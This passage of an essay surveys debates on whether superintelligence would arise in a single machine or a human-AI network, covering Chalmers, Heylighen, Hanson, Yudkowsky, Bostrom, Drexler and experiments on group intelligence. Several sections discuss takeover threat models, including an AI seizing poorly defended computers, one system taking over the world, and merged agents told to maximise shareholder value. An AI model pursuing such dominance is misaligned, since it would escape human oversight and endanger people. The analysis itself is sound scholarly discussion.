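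In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers briefly answered Heylighen's claim about interaction. He argued that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can give a machine a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural setting. This seems right in principle. Heylighen had shown at most that an isolated machine would fail, and a machine can have cameras, hands and conversations without becoming part of a global brain. Systems that learned mainly from text later challenged Heylighen's claim more than robots did.

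The requirement could still mean a long delay. When another commentator doubted that anyone could simulate a brain soon, Chalmers offered what he called seat-of-the-pants estimates. He allowed until the end of the century for individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure, and a third century for "embodiment and environmental interactions". This timetable was cautious rather than his best guess, but it would give the network about three centuries to arrive first.

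Heylighen's point about values is harder to dismiss, because a machine that redesigns itself needs some standard for judging which designs are better. Chalmers called it intriguing that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion to a halt. But he replied that Heylighen's only reason for expecting such a lack was that values require a rich environment, so the problem disappears for a machine that has one. This answers the argument about speed but leaves open which values the machine would acquire. Chalmers had warned in 2010 that learning and evolution give designers only indirect control over a system's values. He thought that if a system cared about scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, people would have no reason to expect to survive in the long run.

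Chalmers counted Heylighen among about seven wholehearted sceptics about the singularity, and complained that several of them, including Heylighen, had not really engaged with his premises. The complaint is partly fair, since Heylighen never said which of the three steps in Chalmers's argument failed. But Heylighen told Goertzel that he believed in a near-term transition to a radically higher level of intelligence, provided it was pictured as a global brain. He rejected other things that people meant by the singularity, namely autonomous superintelligent computers in the near term and an almost infinite speed of progress.

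### The square root

Heylighen illustrated convergence with a pocket calculator example. Pressing the square-root key repeatedly after entering 100 gives 10, then 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, and the results approach 1. Each output becomes the next input, with nothing added from outside, much as in a machine that redesigns itself using only what it already has.

The result depends on which key is pressed. With the squaring key, 100 becomes 10,000 and then 100 million, even though the calculator is just as closed as before. In the table below, *x* is the capability of one generation, and the rule gives the capability of the best successor that generation can build.

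| Rule | Start | Next four generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 100 | 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 | Falls towards 1 |
| 10√*x* | 25 | 50, 70.7, 84.1, 91.7 | Rises towards 100 |
| *x* + 5 | 100 | 105, 110, 115, 120 | Grows without limit |
| 1.1*x* | 100 | 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4 | Grows without limit |

Heylighen's own rule is a poor model of self-improvement, because every machine above 1 builds a worse one and an engineer would stop after the first attempt. The rule 10√*x* supports his case better. Starting from 25, each generation improves on the last by a smaller amount, and ability levels off at 100. But the limit may be very high. A rule of the form *c*√*x* levels off at *c*², so replacing 10 with 1,000 raises the limit from 100 to a million, which is ten thousand times the human level if human ability is 100. Chalmers accepted that physics sets some limit to intelligence, and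 argued only that people are unlikely to be close to it.

Chalmers had also considered diminishing returns. If a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the series ends only about 21 per cent above where it began. His argument excludes such a series by requiring each generation to exceed the previous one by at least a fixed minimum. (He also calls this minimum δ, but here δ is a difference, not a ratio.) After *n* generations, the total gain is at least *n*δ, which eventually exceeds any given level. Chalmers pointed this out in 2012 to the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who had objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. The same condition excludes Heylighen's example.

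But a condition in a definition only specifies what would count as the next generation, and leaves open whether a machine can build one. Chalmers acknowledged this and returned to the proportionality thesis, which both square-root rules violate, since under them a machine four times as capable builds a successor only twice as capable. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the thesis, because he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it. His own evidence for it was thin. He observed that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing of importance. But Turing had colleagues and a body of mathematics to work with, so the example does not show how much one mind contributed.

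A teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested to Chalmers a version of Good's argument that applied to people. If somebody could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every part of the job, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Chalmers thought the brain's limited capacity might well lead to diminishing returns. The same doubt applies to any network that can improve only by improving its human members. Heylighen's network could avoid this problem by adding better software and more machines, but then its growth would come mostly from the technology Chalmers was writing about.

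### Which would come first

Heylighen's claim that every advance also helps the network assumes that the advance reaches the network in time. A company that makes an important advance would have to share it, but Heylighen had just told Goertzel that the companies with the best algorithms kept them secret. The advance would also have to spread before its owner could use it to gain control. If machines were improving quickly, the network could lose a great deal by receiving an invention a few months late.

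In the 2011 interview, Goertzel predicted a different sequence. Someone, possibly his own team, would create human-level AGI on a fairly modest network of computers within a few decades. The global brain would absorb it and become far more intelligent. Some AGIs would then leave the human domain behind, having used the global brain as an incubator. They would advance much faster, in directions humans could not follow, while machines integrated with people would advance at an impressive but fairly modest pace, held back by that connection.

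Heylighen answered that the background knowledge on the internet mattered more than the local machine. Without those trillions of pieces of mostly human-generated data, he argued, an AGI would be unable to solve many practical problems. He also argued that intelligence depended on the bandwidth of contact with the world, and that the whole human population with its smartphones, together with automatic sensors, provided the widest contact available. He thought IBM's question-answering system Watson relied on its database more than the company liked to admit. Goertzel agreed about Watson, but said it was a poor guide to AGI, which would develop its own ideas from what it read. Goertzel's argument was better, because a machine may need human data to begin with and still be able to do without people later.

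Heylighen's expectations about speed also supported Goertzel's case more than his own. He thought progress would follow an S-curve, in which nearly exponential growth becomes steady and then stops for a time. He suspected, from what he called decidedly subjective experience, that the steady phase had begun in about 2000, because change was overwhelming people and reducing their ability to adapt. If that was the reason, it would slow systems that had to wait for people, but it gave no reason to expect a machine working without them to slow down.

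The disagreement became sharper after Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden*, described a benevolent global brain as likely within a few decades. It would know everything needed to solve humanity's problems, be available everywhere, supply any product or service at negligible cost and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. People would use it to develop their abilities and would keep creating new knowledge. Heylighen thought four dangers on the way were the most important:

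- failures that spread through an overconnected system
- "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality
- the loss of human abilities through a passive life
- a conservative backlash against rapid change

Heylighen proposed precautions, including a "global immune system". His list does not cover an artificial system that becomes powerful before the global brain is ready. In the abstract of a later talk, he presented his scenario as a counterweight to gloomy predictions, including ones about superintelligent robots.

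Goertzel made the omission his main objection. His exchange with Heylighen appeared as *Dialogue 11.1* (2015) in *The End of the Beginning*, which he edited with the sociologist Ted Goertzel. He congratulated Heylighen on taking an extreme position "with gusto" and agreed that a benevolent global brain could plausibly become the organising principle of the world. But he saw no strong argument that this was especially likely compared with disasters in which individual AGI systems became superintelligent and dominant before such a global brain emerged.

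The objection holds even if a mature global brain would outperform any separate machine, because one dominant machine could stop the global brain from maturing. To answer Goertzel, Heylighen would have needed an estimate of how quickly each could develop, or a reason why even an immature network could restrain a superintelligent machine. The four steps of 2012 provide neither. The danger never arises if a machine cannot become superintelligent outside the network, but this reply depends entirely on the claim about interaction that Chalmers had answered.

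Goertzel's view always had something in common with Heylighen's. At a 2001 workshop on the global brain in Brussels, he proposed using a powerful AI to guide the intelligence of the whole network, somewhat as attention in the brain focuses many specialised regions on one problem. In a later book, he describes early artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, people and simpler AIs joining in a global brain, and the network, rather than any individual machine, becomes superintelligent. This sequence is much closer to Heylighen's, although Goertzel's network includes AGI from the start.

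### The politics of two singularities

Cadell Last made the contrast between network and machine political. In *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (2017), he expected automation to disrupt work and increase inequality by the early 2020s, and argued that these changes pointed towards a form of control beyond markets and nation-states. In an excerpt reprinted in P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, he contrasted this with two kinds of politics he found among people who expected a singularity through AGI.

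Last attributed a politics of the market to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which competition drives technology forward until it produces godlike machines, and everyone else only has to wait. He saw a politics of the state in Bostrom's presentation at the United Nations on the risks of machine learning. Last thought this concern with control would lead to small, centralised elites, and perhaps to a global state that developed advanced technology in secret. He believed the global brain called for distributed decision-making instead of the state and open access instead of private ownership.

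Last was more willing than most global-brain theorists to admit that nothing guaranteed this. He took from Heylighen the idea that globalisation consists of two processes, growing connections between people and the emergence of institutions to regulate them. The connections were multiplying almost by themselves, under corporate control, while the institutions appeared "totally non-existent". People would have to discuss and decide what those institutions should be. Heylighen had relied more on self-organisation, and Last identified a real weakness in that approach, since more connections between people do not by themselves determine who makes the rules.

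The contrast with AGI is less convincing. Bostrom and others can worry about dangerous machines without supporting government by a secret elite, since open international agreements could also control a technology. The form of the intelligence does not determine its politics either. A public body could own a single powerful machine, and a few companies could own the infrastructure of a global brain, as Heylighen had already noticed with search and recommendations.

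In *The global brain and the emerging economy of abundance*, Goertzel, Goertzel and Goertzel (2017) described two political options for a world with both AGI and a global brain. A central AGI "Nanny" might manage the economy, as a committee of politicians had under state socialism, or open collaboration and networks of exchange might make the state less necessary. Ben Goertzel had earlier proposed an AI Nanny for a different purpose, to prevent anyone from building more advanced machines until people understood the risks. Chalmers replied in 2012 that the Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so an ordinary system would probably overtake it before it was ready. A worldwide project with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this, but Chalmers doubted that the necessary coordination was feasible.

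Last's open and distributed politics assumes that people remain important to the network, but Heylighen expected the need for individual humans to diminish in the long run. His practical reasons for including them in 2011 were that they supplied data, sensed the world and acted on it. He already listed automatic sensors and devices beside them. If machines took over most of those tasks, the network could stay distributed and keep improving while people contributed less and less, until it became an AI collective.

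## One mind or many: Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Drexler, 2008 to 2019

Goertzel objected that one machine might get far enough ahead to stop the global brain from maturing. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008, on a blog they shared, about whether a single project could get that far ahead. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which "foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion. Hanson found it plausible that machines would eventually beat people at nearly all mental tasks, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a sudden gain would stay inside the project that made it or spread through an economy in which people trade parts and copy ideas.

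### A company that keeps its tools to itself

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve one another. If tool A helps people improve B, B helps with C, and C helps with A, all three can improve together, fastest when the cycle is short and each link is strong. Such bursts usually run out quickly, and Hanson counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool would try to start another in private. It would sell a few minor patents, use its best tools to make better ones, and emerge only when its costs were low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

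Hanson thought Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computer tools would be unusually good at improving one another, and he led a skilled team on that plan for years. In 1968 he demonstrated the results, including video conferencing, to a thousand computer professionals. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. He doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much.

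This is good evidence about small teams of people but weaker evidence about machines, because Engelbart's tools saved his engineers time without changing the engineers themselves. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in reply. He thought the most important factor was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs, and that this explained why human brains had taken over the planet while Engelbart had not.

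Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when rivals can see each other's work, follow the same standards and buy parts from one another. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced much less unequal results, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added to it. One of his additions was that many people can use a good design at the same time, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs. The size of the lead therefore depends a good deal on whether the decisive resource is an idea that rivals can copy or hardware that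 one competitor can control.

### The process that nobody has rewritten

Yudkowsky's model starts from optimisation, by which he means hitting small targets in a very large space of possible plans or designs. A car is one such target, since almost any other arrangement of its atoms would be useless for travel. He distinguished optimising processes, such as natural selection and human brains, from their products, such as cats and steam engines. The products have changed enormously, but the processes have hardly changed. Cells and sex improved natural selection, and writing and science improved human thought, but an engineer today has much the same brain as the first farmers. An AI that could redesign its own way of thinking would be the first optimiser able to change every part of itself.

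He illustrated the effect with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, the total return after time *t* is *y* = *mt*. If the investor reinvests it, the return depends on what has already accumulated:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so *y* = e^(*mt*), starting from *y* = 1

Technology was already improving exponentially while the human brains doing the research stayed the same. Yudkowsky thought it would be very odd if progress followed the same curve once the improving computers were doing the research. He expected progress either to die out, because each improvement led to less than one more, or to explode like a pile of uranium that has passed critical mass. A rise slow enough for people to follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In Hanson's summary of the scenario, a single computer could within a few days go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over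 the world.

The equation does not establish this. Growth of 2 per cent a year is exponential but doubles a quantity only every 35 years, while growth of 2 per cent an hour doubles it every 35 hours. The case for a sudden explosion therefore depends on a large *m*, and Yudkowsky admitted he did not believe any mathematics could predict the course of events quantitatively. The equation also describes one system in isolation. If rivals can buy or copy the improvements, they grow at a similar rate and the first project gains little on them.

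Yudkowsky thought self-improvement was the biggest reason to expect a sudden rise. Another was that an AI might gain a great deal of hardware at once. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He also thought that dividing a mind into many parts wasted most of its power. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do what one person can. Similarly, a thousand scientists who have read all the papers in a field between them cannot do what one scientist could do after reading them all, because they have to exchange their thoughts in words.

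The chimpanzees are a less helpful example than they seem, because people outperform them partly by learning what earlier generations discovered, which is an achievement of groups. In *New report*, a 2013 outline of his paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky listed the problem of how to divide the credit between greater individual intelligence and a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge. If most of the credit belongs to accumulated knowledge, human success is evidence for the power of networks.

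### What the historical record can settle

Hanson drew testable predictions from Yudkowsky's model. Growth should have jumped most when a new kind of optimiser appeared, such as natural selection or human culture. Improvements to an existing optimiser, such as sex or writing, should have produced the next largest jumps, and ordinary inventions the smallest. One account of the fossil record lists five dramatic events between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago. Hanson thought that perhaps two of them were improvements to an existing optimiser and that none was a new kind of optimiser. The more recent record is better, and it shows growth rates rising by similar factors with the first humans, farming and industry, whereas the model seems to predict that the rise with the first humans would be by far the largest.

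Hanson also disputed the causes. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. A scientific way of thinking had come and gone in many places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry needed networks of specialists who worked somewhat like scientists, and that such networks could form only once the economy was large enough. If he was right, growth sped up because of how people were connected, with no change in individual brains.

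Still, this was a guess based on a very small sample of three transitions. Hanson also measured population and resource use, while Yudkowsky looked at how improbable the new designs were, and a remarkable design can exist for a long time before it affects the population. In *Surprised by Brains*, a 2008 dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, Yudkowsky argued that someone relying on common sense would have given a negligible probability to what followed the first self-copying molecule. That is probably true, but the same argument would excuse almost any extravagant forecast, so it is a reason to distrust Hanson's method but not to trust Yudkowsky's.

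The disagreement affected what each thought people should do. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the risks of AI, since people would know more about the problem later. This advice is sensible if progress spreads gradually, but under Yudkowsky's scenario it might then be too late to act.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of one project pulling ahead to a much larger audience. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reviewed the book and gave its basic model of growth. Intelligence improves at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"):

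d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

At first, developers supply most of the optimization power, *O*. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so every gain in the system's intelligence, *I*, also increases *O*. Growth then accelerates unless recalcitrance, *R*, rises just as quickly. Bostrom argued that one project could then get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they were.

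Brundage thought the book showed that this deserved serious research but hardly settled the matter, and he collected three doubts. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might block machines' progress, and noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. Hanson repeated that intelligence is a name for doing many mental tasks with many good components, so "there's no one place to improve it". He compared Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining that one blacksmith will create it alone.

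Hanson was asking Bostrom to explain a large difference in productivity. A project with 1 per cent of the world's research effort would have to be 99 times as productive per unit of effort as everyone else just to match the rest of the world. If it kept its discoveries secret, it would also lose the income from selling them. The best answer available to Bostrom was that the project might contain a mind so much better than a human one that it could easily be 99 times as productive.

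Bostrom described three ways a mind could be better. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only much faster. He calculated that a simulated brain running at 10,000 times normal speed could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and improves by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do things that people cannot do in practice at any speed, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. In her notes for the reading group, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Grace explains that the three differ in their "direct reach", the tasks they can do as they are, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others.

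Bostrom held that a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform every cognitive system that exists today, including organisations. He thought present-day humanity might already come close to qualifying by the standards of the Pleistocene. The threshold makes it harder to say whether a network or a machine became superintelligent first, because a machine has to greatly outperform people, while a network has to greatly outperform the civilisation it grew out of.

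### Networks as a supporting route

*SRG 4* (2014), Grace's notes on the book, lists networks and organisations among the possible paths to superintelligence. Groups become more capable through faster communication, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of combining what their members know. Bostrom thought the whole internet was a human network that might become superintelligent, but that brain implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence. He saw organisations as already improving, but gradually.

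His main reason for expecting more from machines was physical. Electronic components can be ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. People can also copy a program, edit it without harming it, and give many copies the same memories and goals. Better organisation gives a network of people none of these advantages, because its members still think at the speed of neurons and explain themselves in sentences. The network can gain them only by giving more of the work to machines.

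A network can still bring machine superintelligence closer, because people in networks do the research. If better funding methods or faster communication doubled AI researchers' productivity, *O* in Bostrom's formula would double without anyone in the network becoming superintelligent. *SRG 4* concludes that most of the paths probably lead to machine superintelligence in the end. Licklider and Good had expected much the same when they treated the partnership between people and computers as an interim stage. Bostrom also warned, as global-brain writers tended not to, that his definition does not imply that a more collectively intelligent society is better off, or even wiser. Such a society could therefore get better at building a dangerous machine without getting better at deciding whether to build it.

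Bostrom also asked whether the internet might one day "wake up" and become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He thought it at least conceivable that a system on the web could have all the computing power and other resources it needed for explosive growth except one crucial ingredient, and "blaze up with superintelligence" when that ingredient arrived. This resembles Vinge's network that wakes up together with its users, but people have a much smaller part in it. They build the network and fill it with information, and a single intellect emerges inside it. That outcome would support the single-system hypothesis, even though the system had grown out of a network.

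### Can a fast mind do whatever a group can?

In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace pointed out that a group benefits from its size only on tasks it can divide, that its members spend effort on communication, and that none of them is as fast as a comparable speed superintelligence. This suggests that a fast mind can do anything a group can, at least as well. In her example, someone working at ten times normal speed looks up a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one.

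Amdahl's law, a formula that computer engineers use to estimate the benefit of adding processors, makes this more exact. If *p* is the share of a task that workers can do in parallel and *n* is the number of workers, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose workers can divide 95 per cent of a task among themselves. The remaining 5 per cent takes as long as before however many people join, so a million workers finish at most 20 times as fast as one. A single mind that works 100 times as fast as one worker finishes the task 100 times as fast, because it also speeds up the 5 per cent that can't be divided.

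The result changes a good deal with *p*.

| Share of the task that workers can divide | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | A million workers | One mind, 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 | 100 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 91 | Just under 100 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 500 | 999 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Grace's argument shows that 100 workers never beat a mind 100 times faster than each of them, since the two sides have the same total capacity. But a million workers beat that mind whenever they can divide more than 99 per cent of the task among themselves, as they can when checking a million photographs but not when proving a theorem in which each step depends on the last. The claim that speed always wins is true only if the two sides have the same total capacity.

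The same law limits the fast mind when it has to wait for physical processes. If a tenth of a one-year project is spent waiting for cells to grow, thinking 100 times faster shortens the project to about 40 days, and thinking infinitely fast shortens it only to 36.5 days. A group cannot make the cells grow faster either, but it can run many experiments at once in different laboratories.

Amdahl's law also treats all workers as interchangeable, and Grace noticed that this leaves out a real strength of groups. People know different things and approach problems differently, so together they can do more productive thinking than one person. She answered that a single fast system could use different approaches at different times. This works for methods the system can learn and switch between, as a mathematician might try algebra and then geometry. It works less well for knowledge the system lacks.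 Wells's specialists were useful because each knew something the others did not, and no one can learn what a farmer has noticed about his soil just by thinking faster. A mind may also carry the same mistaken assumption into every approach it tries, where a colleague with different training would have questioned it. But a fast mind could consult other people to address both problems without becoming a mere member of their group. It might also get some of the variety it needs by training several copies of itself on different material.

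Adding people does not always help a group much either. A participant in Grace's discussion, writing as PhilGoetz, had used four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about the same factor, in which case the total number of advances had hardly changed. He blamed organisation, arguing that a field can pay attention to only so many papers, however many people write them. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thought the easy discoveries had already been made. After one simple experiment, each of his next ones had been much harder. If organisation is the cause, a better network could produce far more science with the people it already has, but if the remaining problems are harder, they will be harder for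 a superintelligent machine too.

### Drexler's services

Hanson had argued that innovation was too scattered for one project to take over. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer already well known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that AI systems could together become able to do everything people do without any one system being able to do it all. He called this comprehensive AI services.

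A service performs a limited task, such as translating a document, with limited resources. Services can also perform the tasks involved in developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants a program to schedule its operations. One service interprets the request and clarifies it with the hospital if needed, a second suggests designs, others build and test the program, and another monitors it in use. The finished scheduler can be far better than any person at scheduling and still be unable to build another scheduler. The ability to take on new tasks belongs to the whole collection of services. As services take over more of AI research, they make better services, which do better research. This can still lead to an intelligence explosion, but without any machine that rewrites itself.

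Drexler thought that earlier writers had confused competence with the ability to learn because people have both. He also argued that a system of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent, since its members can compete and check each other's work. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* later raised the opposite possibility, that simple systems could inadvertently form a super-agent. Drexler had not claimed to rule this out, and had written that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study.

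In Drexler's proposal, people choose the goals and can supervise the results. He argued that basic AI research could run very fast while people only guided and monitored the work, without taking part in it. By the time the services were superintelligent, people would be doing very little of the thinking. The result would be an AI collective under human direction, which fits neither of the two hypotheses well. Developers later began to build systems of this kind from groups of AI agents.

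Drexler expected superintelligent services to exist before anyone built a powerful self-modifying agent. Those services could help governments detect such agents and coordinate against them. This is at least a possible mechanism for restraining a dangerous machine, whereas Heylighen had never explained how an immature global brain would do so. But as Drexler acknowledged, the same services could help somebody build the dangerous agent.

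### Why buyers might want an agent anyway

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, accepted part of this sequence in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He thought AI services would probably be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he doubted that the services would stay separate. He thought it would be hard to make powerful services safe one by one, or to combine weak ones into a system that could compete with a unified agent.

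Ngo used his own essay as an example of work that he could not see how to divide between an understanding service and a writing service. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, drawn from conversations, reading and background knowledge, and he revised that impression as he wrote. Many services would also need the same basic abilities, so a company could save money by building those abilities once, in a system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do. A customer who bought such a system would have roughly the kind of agent that Drexler thought unnecessary.

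A customer who wants to make money, unlike one who wants a translation, may not know or care which services that requires, and will pay for a system that works it out. Drexler answered that a collection of services could do such work just as well, and that competition gave people little reason to hand strategic decisions over to AI. Ngo was not persuaded, arguing that if a chief executive cannot improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the chief executive. It may then join the systems together and tell them to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous, and considered it more relevant than other threats.

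Hanson discussed two more critics in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). Peter McCluskey considered a project to cure cancer in which people break the work into smaller goals and check each one. He thought this might take hours or months longer than using a single agent. He could not think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use the agent, but the cancer project came close enough to unsettle him. Rohin Shah expected services to come first because they need less computing power. But he thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one, since systems trained as a whole had already beaten carefully structured ones at vision and language.

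Hanson thought these critics were repeating an old mistake about companies. Marx and Engels had expected each industry to end up with one main monopolist, but most scholars no longer think that unregulated firms would grow so large. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or a contract would be hard to write, and otherwise it is usually better off buying. By the same reasoning, a large agent should beat separate services only at tasks that need very close coordination. Hanson added that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure.

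The comparison with firms is useful, but some limits on firms may not apply to AI. Large companies work badly partly because managers cannot know everything their employees know, and because employees have interests of their own. Bostrom had pointed out that copies of a program can share memories and goals. If they do, an AI system could grow much larger than any company before it became more efficient to buy services from others.

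## Experiments on groups of people and on people working with AI, 2010 to 2026

Hanson and his critics argued mostly from history and imagined cases. Experiments can test two assumptions behind the network hypothesis. The first is that connected people achieve more than the best of them would alone, and the evidence for it is mixed. The second is that people still add something once capable machines join them. The evidence for this depends heavily on how good the machine is, and machines have improved a great deal since most of the experiments took place.

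### One score for a whole group

A person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind this pattern *g*, or general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether groups show the same pattern. They defined collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. A group could have high collective intelligence by this definition and still do worse than its cleverest member would have done alone.

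In the first study, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources, then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.28. A single factor, *c*, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the next factor for only 18 per cent. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent. In a second study, of 152 groups with two to five members, the first two factors accounted for 44 and 20 per cent.

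A group's *c* score correlated 0.52 with its result at checkers, accounting for about 27 per cent of the variation in groups' results. Neither the average nor the highest IQ in a group significantly predicted its result. The final task in the second study was an architectural design problem, which 63 people also attempted alone. Intelligence predicted how well those individuals did (0.33), but the average intelligence of a group's members did not significantly predict how well the group did.

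Across both studies, *c* was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (r = 0.26) and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (r = −0.41). Groups with more women scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. Woolley and colleagues thought it might be much easier to raise the intelligence of a group than that of a person, for example with better electronic tools for working together. Engelbart had hoped to raise an organisation's "collective IQ" in much the same way.

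### The dispute over the factor

Riedl, Kim and colleagues, including Woolley, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021) and again found strong support for a general factor. The way members worked together predicted it best, followed by individual skill and then group composition. Rowe, Hattie and Munro objected in *High-performing teams* (2024) that all 22 studies were the team's own and that the analysis left out other published tests, most of which did not support a general factor.

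The results depend to a worrying degree on who ran the study. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) collected 19 samples, 7 of them from researchers with no connection to Woolley. Woolley and her co-authors reproduced the factor in all their attempts, while all the independent attempts failed partly or completely. The reason could be innocent, because the independent researchers often used different tests, and about 80 per cent of all the studies were too small to detect the expected correlations reliably. Across eight samples, *c* still predicted how well a group did on a separate task, but the correlation was only 0.26. That accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences between groups, compared with 27 per cent for checkers in 2010. The members' average IQ predicted performance even less well (0.06), though three earlier meta-analyses had put that correlation at about 0.28.

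Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six of the samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also suspected that some participants made little effort. A group that hardly tries will do badly at everything, so scores on different tasks will correlate even if groups have no general ability. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data did not support this explanation, but agreed that the field needed better measures.

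Other critics accept that groups differ in general ability but think the members' intelligence explains the differences. Rowe, Hattie and Munro cite studies by Bates and Gupta in which average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences in group scores. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) gave 105 pairs of people problems that each had one correct answer. The members' intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's. Skill at reading emotions still helped, but equal turn-taking made no difference. Giving individuals and pairs versions of the same reasoning test probably inflated this correlation.

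Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. In a review summarised by Rowe, Hattie and Munro, Graf-Drasch and colleagues found a single factor across well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, but several factors across less structured ones such as planning or settling a conflict. Overall, groups probably have some general ability, but it predicts much less than it seemed to in 2010, and nobody has shown convincingly that it is independent of how clever the members are.

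The network hypothesis is more plausible if a group's ability comes mainly from how its members work together, because better communication could then raise that ability a good deal. If it comes mainly from the members' own ability, the obvious way to improve a group is to add a more capable member, and AI is the most capable one available for a growing number of tasks.

### When a group beats its best member

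Blanchard's pairs scored 86 per cent on a test of medical decisions, compared with 55 per cent for people working alone. But the 55 per cent is the average of both members' scores, so a pair that adopted the better member's answers would also beat it.

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, made the stricter comparison. Participants assigned students to rooms, trying to suit the students as well as possible while obeying rules, such as keeping two particular students from being neighbours. The researchers could make the task more complex by adding students, rooms and rules without changing anything else. Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, but only when the task was complex.

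Efficiency here combines speed with quality. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, the groups' solutions got worse as the task became more complex, but their gain in speed more than made up for it. Someone who needs the best possible answer and can wait might therefore still prefer the best individual. Most laboratory studies use very simple tasks, so they may underestimate how well groups do the complicated work that people usually give to teams.

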